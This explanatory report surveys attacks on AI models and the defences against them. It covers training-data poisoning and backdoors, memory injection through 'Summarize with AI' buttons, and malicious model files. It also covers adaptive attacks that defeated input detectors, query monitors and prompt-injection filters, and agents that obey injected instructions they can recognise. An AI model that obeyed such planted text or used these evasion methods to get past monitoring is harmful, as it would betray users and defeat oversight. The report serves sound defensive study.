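However, gibberish does little harm, and Souly and colleagues did not establish that 250 documents could plant a more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, during this first stage of training. They found a similar pattern when they trained finished models further on poisoned examples that made them obey harmful requests after a trigger. The largest commercial models have many times more than 13 billion parameters and go through later training that might remove a backdoor. In some of the experiments, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor.

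The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, but an attacker would have to get them past a developer's selection and filtering. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this can be cheap for some collections. Certain image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domain names in those addresses had expired. Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone could have bought enough of these domain names for $60 to control 0.01% of the images in one of the datasets.

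### Websites written for chatbots

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, although the sites have few human readers. Some researchers concluded that its operators were writing for AI systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

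Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited Pravda sites, mostly on subjects that better sources had barely covered. The questions probably explain part of the difference, because NewsGuard chose claims the network was known to promote.

Neither test shows that the articles had changed a model's parameters. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so a false article can affect an answer on the day it appears, without any training. A chatbot's link to a Pravda page suggests that it searched the web. To establish poisoning, a researcher would have to turn off web search and compare models trained with and without the articles, which only a developer could easily do.

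Artists have openly tried to poison image generators with Nightshade, a tool that University of Chicago researchers released in 2024. It alters pictures so that a model trained on them may learn, for example, to draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. The artists want to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. Nightshade works in its developers' experiments, but those experiments don't show whether any commercial model has trained on enough altered pictures to be damaged.

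### Instructions in an assistant's memory

The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft reported in February 2026 affect a different kind of stored data, the notes an AI assistant saves for later conversations. Clicking one can make the assistant save a note to trust the company behind the website. If the visitor asks weeks later which accounting software to buy, the assistant may retrieve that note and recommend the company's product.

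Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this type from 31 companies in 14 industries. These are real attempts by businesses to influence other people's assistants, but the count doesn't measure how many assistants saved the instruction or how many users received a biased recommendation.

Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". It resembles poisoning because the planted data affects later answers, but it works through prompt injection and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It affects one user at a time, and that user can delete the saved note. A backdoor in the parameters would affect everyone who uses the model, and the developer might have to retrain the model to remove it.

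### Malware in model files

News reports sometimes use "poisoned model" to mean a file that contains ordinary malware. Many developers download models from public collections such as Hugging Face. Some of these files use pickle, a Python format that can run commands when the file is loaded. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face. One gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it, though JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded some of the files.

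The commands would do the same damage even if the model's parameters were random numbers. Developers can avoid the problem by using a format such as safetensors, which stores the parameters without any code.

A safe file format doesn't protect against changes to a model's parameters. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open language model so that it would output the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that closely resembled the original developer's. The model otherwise behaved almost normally. The edit changed the model's parameters and added no malicious command for a malware scanner to find.

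## What decides whether a demonstrated attack is taken up by real attackers?

An attacker used the injection into Cline's issue bot within about eight days of its publication. By contrast, researchers have known how to compute adversarial examples for neural networks since 2013, and the method hardly appears in criminal cases. The usual explanation is that attackers want money, access or publicity, and generally choose the working method that takes the least money and effort.

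### When a calculated attack pays

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) applied this argument to the altered road signs that researchers had used to mislead image models. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and doesn't depend on which model the car uses.

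The comparison slightly understates the advantage of stickers, because people will notice a fallen sign and put it back up. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may stay usable for longer or be easier to deny. But they looked for a real product where an attacker would need to make a completely undetectable change, and found no convincing example. People who watch a pirated boxing match, for instance, will put up with cropped edges or a recording of a television screen.

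*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) gives similar examples. An attacker who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can alter the medical record more easily than the scan that a model reads. Criminals can get malware past antivirus software by using ready-made "packing" programs that disguise a file's contents.

Suppose a seller earns $20 from each knife photograph that the marketplace publishes. Smearing the blade works for 30% of photographs, while a calculated change works for 90% but needs a program that costs $5,000 to build. The program earns an average of 0.6 × $20 = $12 more per photograph submitted, so it pays for itself after 417 photographs, and a seller with ten knives will keep smearing. If the marketplace trains its filter on smeared blades and their success rate drops to 5%, the program pays for itself after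 295. If the rate stays at 30% but 50 sellers share the cost, each needs nine photographs to recover their share.

A calculated attack can be worthwhile even while simpler ones still sometimes work, if the attacker operates on a large scale or can share a tool. It is less worthwhile when simple attacks are easy to retry. If each newly smeared version has an independent 30% chance of success and failures have no consequences, an attacker who makes seven attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once without using any program.

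Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a July 2022 Twitter discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues. He said that the optimisation takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable trace. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if someone used them on a large scale, and that the attacker would then have to rewrite the tool.

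Battista Biggio, a co-author of the gradient attack on PDF detectors, replied that his group had never tried to get past a complete antivirus product. They wanted to show that some designs were much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two men had different attackers in mind, because Berlin was talking about mass attacks, while many research papers assume a subtle attacker with few targets.

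Many criminals need volume to make money. A single spam post on Facebook earns very little, so spammers have to publish many, which exposes them to the site's checks for automation. A spammer who carefully imitates an ordinary user is harder to catch but earns much less.

### What two contests reveal about effort

The 2021 phishing contest provides rare data on how attackers spend their time. The organisers ranked the four successful teams by how few queries they used.

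| Place | Queries | First recorded submission | Last recorded submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winners were the most efficient by number of queries. But they were two people who finished on the last day, while the third-place contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. If they all worked from the start, the winners spent 84 person-days and the third-place contestant spent 12, a seventh as many. (Apruzzese and colleagues put the difference at eight times.) These are calendar days, and nobody recorded the hours worked. The winners also said they had waited to see how others did, so they may have worked much less than this estimate.

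The public ranking influenced the teams' choices. From day 12, everyone knew that a winning entry needed fewer than 608 queries. The winners said they dropped their plan to copy the detectors' models when they saw how few queries the leader had used. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that without the ranking, the winners might have kept to that plan, which needs more queries but perhaps less human effort.

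Unlike the contestants, a phisher isn't competing to use the fewest queries. If a detector doesn't limit queries, 9,982 automated ones could easily cost less than 12 days of an expert's time. The contest therefore fits the idea that attackers respond to costs, but it gives no reason to think manual work is always cheaper.

In a malware contest a year earlier, a simple method won outright. Contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and had to get them past several detectors. One detector, which had an added defence against repeated probing, stopped 77% of the submitted malware. The winning attackers embedded each malicious program in another program, which got all 50 past every detector, including that one.

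### What researchers demonstrate

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at the attacks that researchers publish. Four leading security conferences accepted 1,549 papers between 2019 and 2021, of which 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Among these 88 papers:

| Feature | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Considered only deep learning, which uses neural networks | 89% |
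| Used images | 63% |
| Used malware, phishing or intrusion data | 5% |
| Tested a real machine learning system | 20% |
| Released source code | 51% |
| Never mentioned costs | 27% |

A criminal who read a typical paper would learn how to alter pictures so that the researchers' own model got them wrong. To use the method against a phishing detector, the criminal would still have to turn it into changes to a working web page, get past the detector's other components and find out whether the attempt had succeeded. Berlin called this engineering expensive. More than half of the papers measured some of what an attack requires, such as the number of queries, but they often left out people's time.

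The survey covers only security conferences and ends before the public release of ChatGPT, so it can't be applied to current research on language models. Some researchers had already noticed the same gap. Carlini asked his colleagues, "Do we have real attacks yet?" in *Adversarial attacks that matter*, and urged them to attack real systems under realistic assumptions. He pointed out that in malware detection, an attacker would be able to make almost no queries and wouldn't know the model, and the usual limits on the size of a change would be irrelevant.

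### Conditions that favour uptake

An attack becomes more attractive when it takes less effort to prepare or offers a larger reward. Public parameters reduce the effort because the attacker can test inputs in private. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. Attackers can also use visible feedback, such as a score or an immediate refusal, to see which attempts to build on. If the resulting tool or text is reusable, other attackers don't have to repeat the work. The reward is larger when the target is more valuable or when the model is part of an agent that can run commands or send data.

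The cases from earlier sections met these conditions to different degrees:

| Case | What favoured the attacker | Who is known to have done it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages with altered logos | Simple, reusable tricks; valuable passwords | Phishers |
| Face verification in Shanghai | False invoices worth about $76 million | Fraudsters |
| Copying Claude | Visible answers; valuable abilities | Chinese AI companies, according to Anthropic |
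| Cline's issue bot | A published text to copy; access to many computers; an agent that could run commands | An unknown attacker |
| Cylance's antivirus | A model inside the product; visible scores; reusable text | Researchers |
| Gmail's file-type model | Public parameters; a service with a huge number of users | Researchers |
| EchoLeak | Confidential company data; an assistant that could retrieve it | Researchers |

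Public parameters seem to matter less than one might expect. Nothing published about the first four cases suggests that the attackers had the model's parameters, whereas researchers had full access to the models in the Cylance and Gmail cases. Full access makes the calculation easier, but according to Berlin the calculation was never the part that took the most resources. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models, yet there has been no known wave of calculated attacks on them.

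Real attackers are probably more likely to take up an attack if its material can be reused and the targeted model can take actions. An altered photograph gets only one knife listed for sale, whereas the text in Cline's issue title took almost no effort to copy and led to about 4,000 downloads of an unauthorised program.

Seven well-documented cases are too few to establish a rule, and fixes by the systems' owners also affected whether attackers took up an attack. Google had already deployed a defence in Gmail when the researchers published their attack, and Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so criminals who read about either attack had little left to exploit.

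### Do most organisations need robust models?

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need a robust model, meaning one that an attacker can't easily fool. Training a robust model can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and the model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

They compare the costs with a simple formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model handles attacks as accurately as other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models break even when

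z = p·A.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Adversarial training reduced the accuracy of Gmail's file-type model from 99% to 97%. By this formula, the training would be worthwhile only if more than 2% of all files were attacks on that model.

The answer changes when an attack costs more than an ordinary error. A bank that approves a loan by mistake can often get the money back, but a fraudster may have moved it abroad. If an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

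z = r·p·A / (1 − p + r·p).

With r = 100, one attack in 10,000 inputs justifies losing 0.94 points, almost as much as one in 100 did before.

Raff and colleagues therefore make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also consider robust models one of the few workable defences for products such as Cylance's antivirus, which anyone can buy and take apart. In other cases they prefer ordinary measures, such as asking for a credit card for access to a model. For the Shanghai tax system, they suggest registering people in person. They expect the advice to become outdated, because once a company has closed the easier routes, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort.

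Model theft now looks more worthwhile than Raff, who works at the security company CrowdStrike, and his co-authors expected. They thought building a model would be easier than stealing one, and that a thief would always lag behind the original. Their example was a translation service with over 100 languages, where an attacker would have to repeat the copying for more than 5,000 language pairs. But Anthropic linked more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba alone. If its account is even partly right, some companies find copying worth the trouble, perhaps because they want only certain skills and can copy those more cheaply than they can develop them.

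### Do missing reports mean missing attacks?

A company has to estimate p, but it can count only the attacks it notices. If it notices one in ten, the real p is ten times its estimate, and a robust model may be worth having after all.

Raff and colleagues attribute the lack of observed attacks to the difficulty of white-box attacks in the real world. But some attacks may have gone uncounted because investigators can rarely prove that someone calculated an evasive input. Raff and colleagues also started mainly from MITRE's case studies and excluded attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Tay, so their list was bound to contain few of the simple attacks that criminals seem to prefer.

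Under-reporting can explain the lack of reported cases better for some attacks than for others. Successful evasion often has a visible result, such as a knife for sale on an online marketplace or spam in an inbox. The marketplace may never learn how the seller changed the photograph, but it will probably hear about the knife. Large-scale evasion would therefore be hard to overlook, even if its method stayed unknown.

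Extraction has no such visible result. The US security agencies say the copying campaigns against American models began by late 2024, but the most detailed accounts came out only in 2026. So a lack of public reports was poor evidence that nobody was extracting models, and the same may be true of backdoors.

A company can also estimate an upper limit for p. Raff and colleagues recommend regularly checking a random sample of a model's predictions by hand. If the marketplace checked 3,000 random uploads and found no knife that the filter had missed, it could be about 95% confident that such failures made up less than 0.1% of uploads. This estimate would hold whether sellers smeared the blades or calculated their changes. The check would not find extraction, because the model answers extraction requests correctly.

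### Gartner's forecast

The research and advisory company Gartner predicted in *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020) that through 2022, 30% of all "AI cyberattacks" would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the forecast as 30% of all cyberattacks. That version is almost certainly false, because these methods would have had to account for 30% of a total that includes ordinary phishing and ransomware.

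The original version is hard to check because Gartner did not define an AI cyberattack. On the same page, its example of how attackers use AI is a phishing email written with the help of machine learning. Suppose investigators found 1,000 attacks of that kind and 30 attacks on models, 20 of which used one of the three methods. The three methods would account for 2% of AI cyberattacks if both kinds count, and 67% if only attacks on models do.

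Anyone testing such a forecast would have to settle the definition in advance, take a random sample of investigated incidents and record the method used in each. They would also need a rule for counting attacks, because a copying campaign with 151 million exchanges could count as one attack or as thousands, one for each account involved.

Gartner's survey results don't fill this gap. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* reports that 41% of organisations told Gartner about some kind of AI security incident, and that 27% of these incidents were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure. Neither figure separates attacks on a model from ordinary break-ins.

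More recent forecasts have similar problems. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that AI applications would drive half of all security incident response work by 2028, which measures effort, not attacks. In August, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents would exploit weak access controls and prompt injection. The August forecast is more specific, but it combines an old security problem with a new one, so it could come true without showing what share of the attacks used prompt injection.

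### What practitioners know about these attacks

Few organisations could have supplied the data for such a test. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies in 2020, and most participants did not know how to answer questions about attacks on machine learning. According to Raff and colleagues, only six of the companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey, possibly the same one, in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models.

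Later surveys had similar results. Boenisch and colleagues questioned 72 practitioners in 2021 and found little awareness of security threats, partly because getting a product to work came first. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and Apruzzese and colleagues sum up the general response as "Why do so?"

The most recent survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), covered only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with education in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, but the survey found no statistically significant link for education in machine learning. The p-value, the probability of finding at least as strong a link by chance if none exists, was 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, on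 either side of the conventional limit of 0.05. This difference is weak evidence, because with so few participants one different answer could have changed the result.

These surveys measure what defenders know and do, so they can't show how often attackers strike. Practitioners who give such attacks a low priority may be unaware of the risk, or they may have judged correctly that stolen passwords are a bigger one. Poor preparation also gives attackers less reason to try anything complicated, since an intruder may not need an adversarial example if access controls and permissions are weak. When Anderson's team at Microsoft tested systems that relied on machine learning, these controls were still the most important protection.

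### Would AI agents make the engineering cheaper?

AI agents that write and test code could reduce the cost that Berlin considered decisive. This is an inference from his remark and the work such agents do, not from a documented attack. If an agent built the seller's $5,000 program for $50, the program would pay for itself after five photographs. An agent might also rewrite the program quickly each time the marketplace blocked its output, which would weaken Berlin's argument that defenders can make an attack useless within hours.

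But agents would make simple attacks less work too. The seller could have an agent smear and upload hundreds of versions of the same photograph, and the marketplace could use agents to update its filter. If agents reduced the work of smearing and of engineered attacks by the same proportion, the seller would still prefer smearing wherever it worked. Easier engineering would make the most difference where simple tricks already fail and a single success is worth a lot, as with a bank's identity checks.

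## What monitoring does detect these attacks, and how well does it hold up?

Some monitoring tools built to detect attacks on models examine each input for signs of tampering, some compare a user's queries over time, and others search text for hidden instructions. Most did well in their developers' tests but much worse against adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past a particular defence. Checks outside the model, on accounts, actions and the origin of data, look more promising, but researchers have attacked them less.

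### Detecting altered inputs

An input detector checks photographs or files for signs of alteration, and rejects any that appear altered or sends them to a person. For example, a developer might train a second neural network to tell altered photographs from originals. This works only if altered photographs share a feature that ordinary ones lack.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past all ten of the published detection methods they examined. Many failed even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use. The two concluded that the properties researchers had considered intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic.

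Tramèr (2021) gave a more general reason for pessimism in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proved that anyone with a robust detector could, in principle, use it to build a robust classifier, which researchers have largely failed to do despite years of trying.

Suppose the marketplace had a detector that labelled every original photograph correctly. For any change of up to 0.06 per pixel, it would either give the right label or reject the photograph. The seller uploads a knife photograph with every pixel changed by 0.03. If the detector accepts it, the label is correct. If the detector rejects it, the marketplace searches all photographs within 0.03 of the upload until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that photograph.

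The search must succeed, because the seller's original photograph is within 0.03 of the upload and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different photograph first, but it differs from the original by at most 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 per pixel. Within that range, every photograph the detector accepts has the right label. The marketplace would therefore have a classifier that no change of up to 0.03 could fool. In general, a detector that works up to a distance ε gives a classifier that works up to ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

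Nobody could run this classifier, because it would have to search more than 10^11,000 photographs, given about 15 possible values for each of 10,000 pixels. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because researchers don't know how to build such a robust classifier even with unlimited computing. The evidence suggests that they don't have enough training data, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did.

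Tramèr used the proof to check published claims. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the best classifiers were right about 79% of the time when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. If a detector really achieved 90% for changes of 8 steps, the proof implies that a classifier could achieve 90% for changes of 4, which would have been a breakthrough. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any known, though none of the developers had claimed such an advance. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely. The claims for detectors with a mathematical proof of robustness were more modest and were consistent with Tramèr's result.

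The theorem applies to a detector that must withstand every possible change within a set distance. It doesn't rule out detectors that catch smeared blades or attackers who make no effort to avoid detection. It also covers only detectors that judge one input at a time, so it doesn't apply to one that checks everything a seller has uploaded.

### Comparing queries over time

A query attack produces a series of similar inputs, such as 800 nearly identical photographs of one knife. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and checking it for such series.

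One detection system converted each image into a short list of numbers and compared it with earlier images from the same account. If a new image was too close, on average, to the 50 most similar earlier images, the system banned the account. An attacker could avoid this by opening more accounts.

Blacklight, a later system, kept one history for all accounts. It rounded each image's pixel values so that small changes mostly disappeared, then computed fingerprints of many segments of the image and stored 50 of them. If a new image shared too many fingerprints with an earlier one, Blacklight refused to classify it. Its developers reported that none of the attacks they tested succeeded. The history had to be cleared about once a day, but they estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

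Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that a system's refusals helped the attacker. Their program worked out from the rejected queries how different its next ones had to be. In tests on four systems, including Blacklight, the success rate of the best attacks rose from close to 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. When the researchers modified the defences, the attacks still succeeded at a high rate.

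A stricter comparison would catch more attackers but also flag more honest customers, such as a seller who uploads ten photographs of the same lamp. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identifies such accidental similarity as a source of false alarms and proposes analysing whole sequences of queries instead of comparing them one by one.

The results for malware are mixed. *MalProtect* (2023) describes a query monitor for malware classifiers that detected attacks after two to seven queries, depending on the dataset. Attackers evaded earlier query monitors at least 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded MalProtect at most about 18% of the time. MalProtect's developers ran this test themselves, and Blacklight also did very well in its developers' tests.

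No query monitor can detect an attack that the attacker prepares elsewhere, as was possible with Gmail's public file-type model.

Query histories could also help against extraction. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) points out that some copying methods make each query by slightly altering the last one, which also produces a series of similar queries. Searching for near-identical inputs would not have exposed the copying of Claude, though, because those queries were varied.

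### Filters for injected instructions

Many companies put a filter between an AI agent and the text it reads. The filter is usually a small language model trained on examples of harmless text and prompt injections. It scores each web page, email or tool result for signs of prompt injection, and the software withholds anything that scores too high. Companies like filters largely because they can add one without changing the agent.

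In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's restrictions). Most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants, and beat most of them over 90% of the time.

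Four of the 12 defenses tested were filters. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Many of the successful texts resembled ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

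These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. The automated attack received the filter's score after every attempt, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. The contestants had less information but still succeeded in every scenario. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded 100% of the time.

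The researchers still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Most of the planted texts found on the web are crude, so a filter may stop many of them. It is less likely to stop a careful attacker who can test texts against the same filter.

Another open question is whether several different kinds of detector would work better together. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that they would if they used unrelated kinds of evidence, such as the origin of a text and disagreement between models, because an attacker would then have to evade all of them at once. Combined filters failed in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but three of the four filters tested were similar models trained on similar data, so that result doesn't refute the argument.

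### Independent tests of filters

Even without an adaptive attacker, a filter's published score may not predict its performance in a customer's system. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 filters on text that agents receive. To collect harmless tool results, he replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in two agent test collections, AgentDojo and τ-bench. He then planted known injections and repeated the calls. A third collection, BIPIA, contains injections in emails, tables and answers about code.

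The table covers five of the filters. The false-alarm column uses each filter's normal setting, and the other columns use a setting that flags 1% of harmless text in that collection.

| Filter | False alarms on AgentDojo | Caught in AgentDojo | Caught in τ-bench | Caught in BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
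| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard had an excellent result on BIPIA but caught almost nothing in AgentDojo at the same false-alarm rate. The difference seems to come from its training data, which included 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA, so part of that test was familiar. The training data also included many of the attacks used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of those attacks and 55.8% of the τ-bench attacks that were not in its training data, so training on the wording of an attack did not help it detect that attack inside a tool result.

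False alarms add up because an agent reads several tool results for each task. AgentDojo's tasks average 3.5 tool results, and ProtectAI v2 would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard wrongly flagged a message confirming that the user's password had changed. Attacks are much rarer in a real system than in these tests, so most of a filter's alarms can be false even if it rarely flags harmless text. Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection.

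Horizon-Labs did best on both agent collections, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests. But his attacks were fixed in advance, so he treats all the detection rates as upper bounds. He also chose the 1% setting using the same harmless texts he later tested the filters on, which slightly favours the filters.

The same filter did less well on legal contracts. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested 11 filters and found none that was usable for this purpose or clearly better than a simple search for suspicious phrases. Horizon-Labs had the highest detection score, but it mostly detected that a contract had been edited, whether or not the edit was hostile. Version 2 of ProtectAI's filter raised more than ten times as many false alarms as version 1. Liu's results for AgentDojo were similar, with false-alarm rates of 30.1% for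 version 2 and 3.5% for version 1, so a newer version isn't necessarily better.

Developers of new filters often report that older ones fail. According to *WebAgentGuard* (2026), the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught only 2.06% of attacks in a test with deceptive website pop-ups, while the developers' own filter did much better. *WARD* (2026) reports near-perfect detection on four collections of unfamiliar attacks. Its developers trained it against an attacker program that kept adapting, a better method than training on a fixed list. Both results come from developers testing their own filters. Independent tests are also limited. For example, *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test collection for injection filters, deliberately leaves out attackers who respond to the filter's answers.

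A buyer can learn more from a trial on its own data. Liu recommends testing the filter on the agent's real tool results, measuring detection at a low false-alarm rate and finding out what the developers trained the filter on. *The Attacker Moves Second* also gives a reason to hire people who know exactly how the chosen filter works and have them attack it.

### Can the model recognise an attack by itself?

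Developers also train agents to ignore injected instructions, which reduces the number of successful attacks. In a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests for agents, found an average attack success rate of 19.6%. Newer or larger models did not always resist attacks better. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

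A model that detects injections well may still be unsafe as an agent. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that some models identified an injection when asked to look for one but still obeyed it while carrying out a task. Its dataset contains 38,675 pairs of attacked and harmless web pages, 32,187 of them based on injections found on real websites. When a program revised the injections in response to each agent's behaviour, they succeeded 78.79% of the time on average.

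Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An adaptive attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some tasks were apparently much harder to attack than others. A monitor that counts failed attempts and stops an attacker after two or three could greatly reduce the success rate, as long as it can link the attempts to the same person.

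### Facebook's four layers

Attackers improved the attacks on query monitors and filters by learning from each answer. Facebook's anti-spam system reveals less to an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues describe it as a funnel with four layers that an attacker has to get through one after another.

The automation layer looks for scripts, browser extensions and other programs. It stops most attempts to query the system many times in a short period, including attempts by people who have not logged in. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts and stolen access tokens. The activity layer examines what the account does, such as whom it contacts and how quickly it acts.

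Only the application layer checks the content, for example by scanning a picture for nudity. The first three layers should already have removed most large-scale abuse, and most of the remaining violations come from real users acting on a small scale. Academic attacks usually target only an application-layer classifier.

The layers also share information. If the access layer flags an account as slightly suspicious, the activity layer can limit it to fewer actions per hour without blocking it. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer acted, so changing the picture and trying again reveals little. Feng and colleagues' method depends on clear refusals, so it would probably work less well here, though nobody has published such a test.

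Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, explain the design but give no detection rates for its layers. The design may also keep honest users from learning why Facebook blocked them or how to correct a mistake.

### Limits on what an agent may do

For agents, the surrounding layers can include rules that ordinary software enforces whenever the model tries to use a tool. The company might let its assistant read any supplier's website but send email only to addresses that an employee has approved. A hidden paragraph can still make the model try to send a confidential file elsewhere, but the software will block the email.

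Narisetty and colleagues compare several systems of this type. One of them, Progent, checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack tailored to Progent's rules, which succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

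This is encouraging because adaptive attacks sharply raised the success rate against filters. But the researchers, who work at the company LaunchSafe, used one weak model and one handwritten attack. They call the result a single data point and say stronger attacks remain untested.

The rules can also interfere with legitimate work. CaMeL, another system, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. It completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. It also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes each task more expensive.

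Google uses similar rules for Gemini in its Workspace office products. The rules Gavish lists are for requesting the user's confirmation, checking web addresses, and limiting which tools the agent may use one after another. Google can change these rules through a central settings system faster than it can retrain a model, which helps when a new attack appears. Google reports that its training has lowered the success rate of attacks, but it gives no figures and ran the tests itself.

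A refused tool call is also useful evidence for a security team. If an assistant that should be summarising a web page tries to email a contract to a stranger, the log records an action the task did not require. Rules that restrict tool calls can't catch a false summary, because the assistant is allowed to write summaries.

### Checking where data came from

Rules about actions work better when the software tracks which data is trusted. An agent might label an employee's request as trusted and everything from the web as untrusted. Once the agent has read the supplier's page, the software could require an employee's approval before any payment. Narisetty and colleagues trace this idea to the Biba model of the 1970s, under which a program that has read unreliable data may no longer change reliable data.

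The labels can be wrong from the start. If an employee copies the supplier's hidden paragraph into the chat window, the software treats it as the employee's own request. FIDES, a system that uses such labels, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Information can also leak indirectly, for instance when an untrusted email influences which of two permitted actions the agent takes.

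Records of where training data came from could also help against poisoning. If the webmail provider stored which account had clicked "not spam" on each message, it could remove the spammer's clicks after discovering the fake accounts and retrain the filter. It would have to keep those records until well after training. For image collections stored as web addresses, developers can save a fingerprint of each picture and reject any picture that later changes. This would catch pictures replaced by someone who bought an expired domain name, but not pictures that were already malicious when the developers first collected them.

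### What a security team would need to record

All these methods need records that ordinary server logs often lack. The most useful ones depend on the attack:

| Record | What it makes possible | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | Scoring the same photograph again | Storage; personal data |
| Fingerprint of the input | Finding near-copies across accounts | Links between customers |
| Output and score | Finding uploads that stay just below the threshold | Helps attackers if it leaks |
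| Model version | Reproducing a decision after retraining | Keeping old models |
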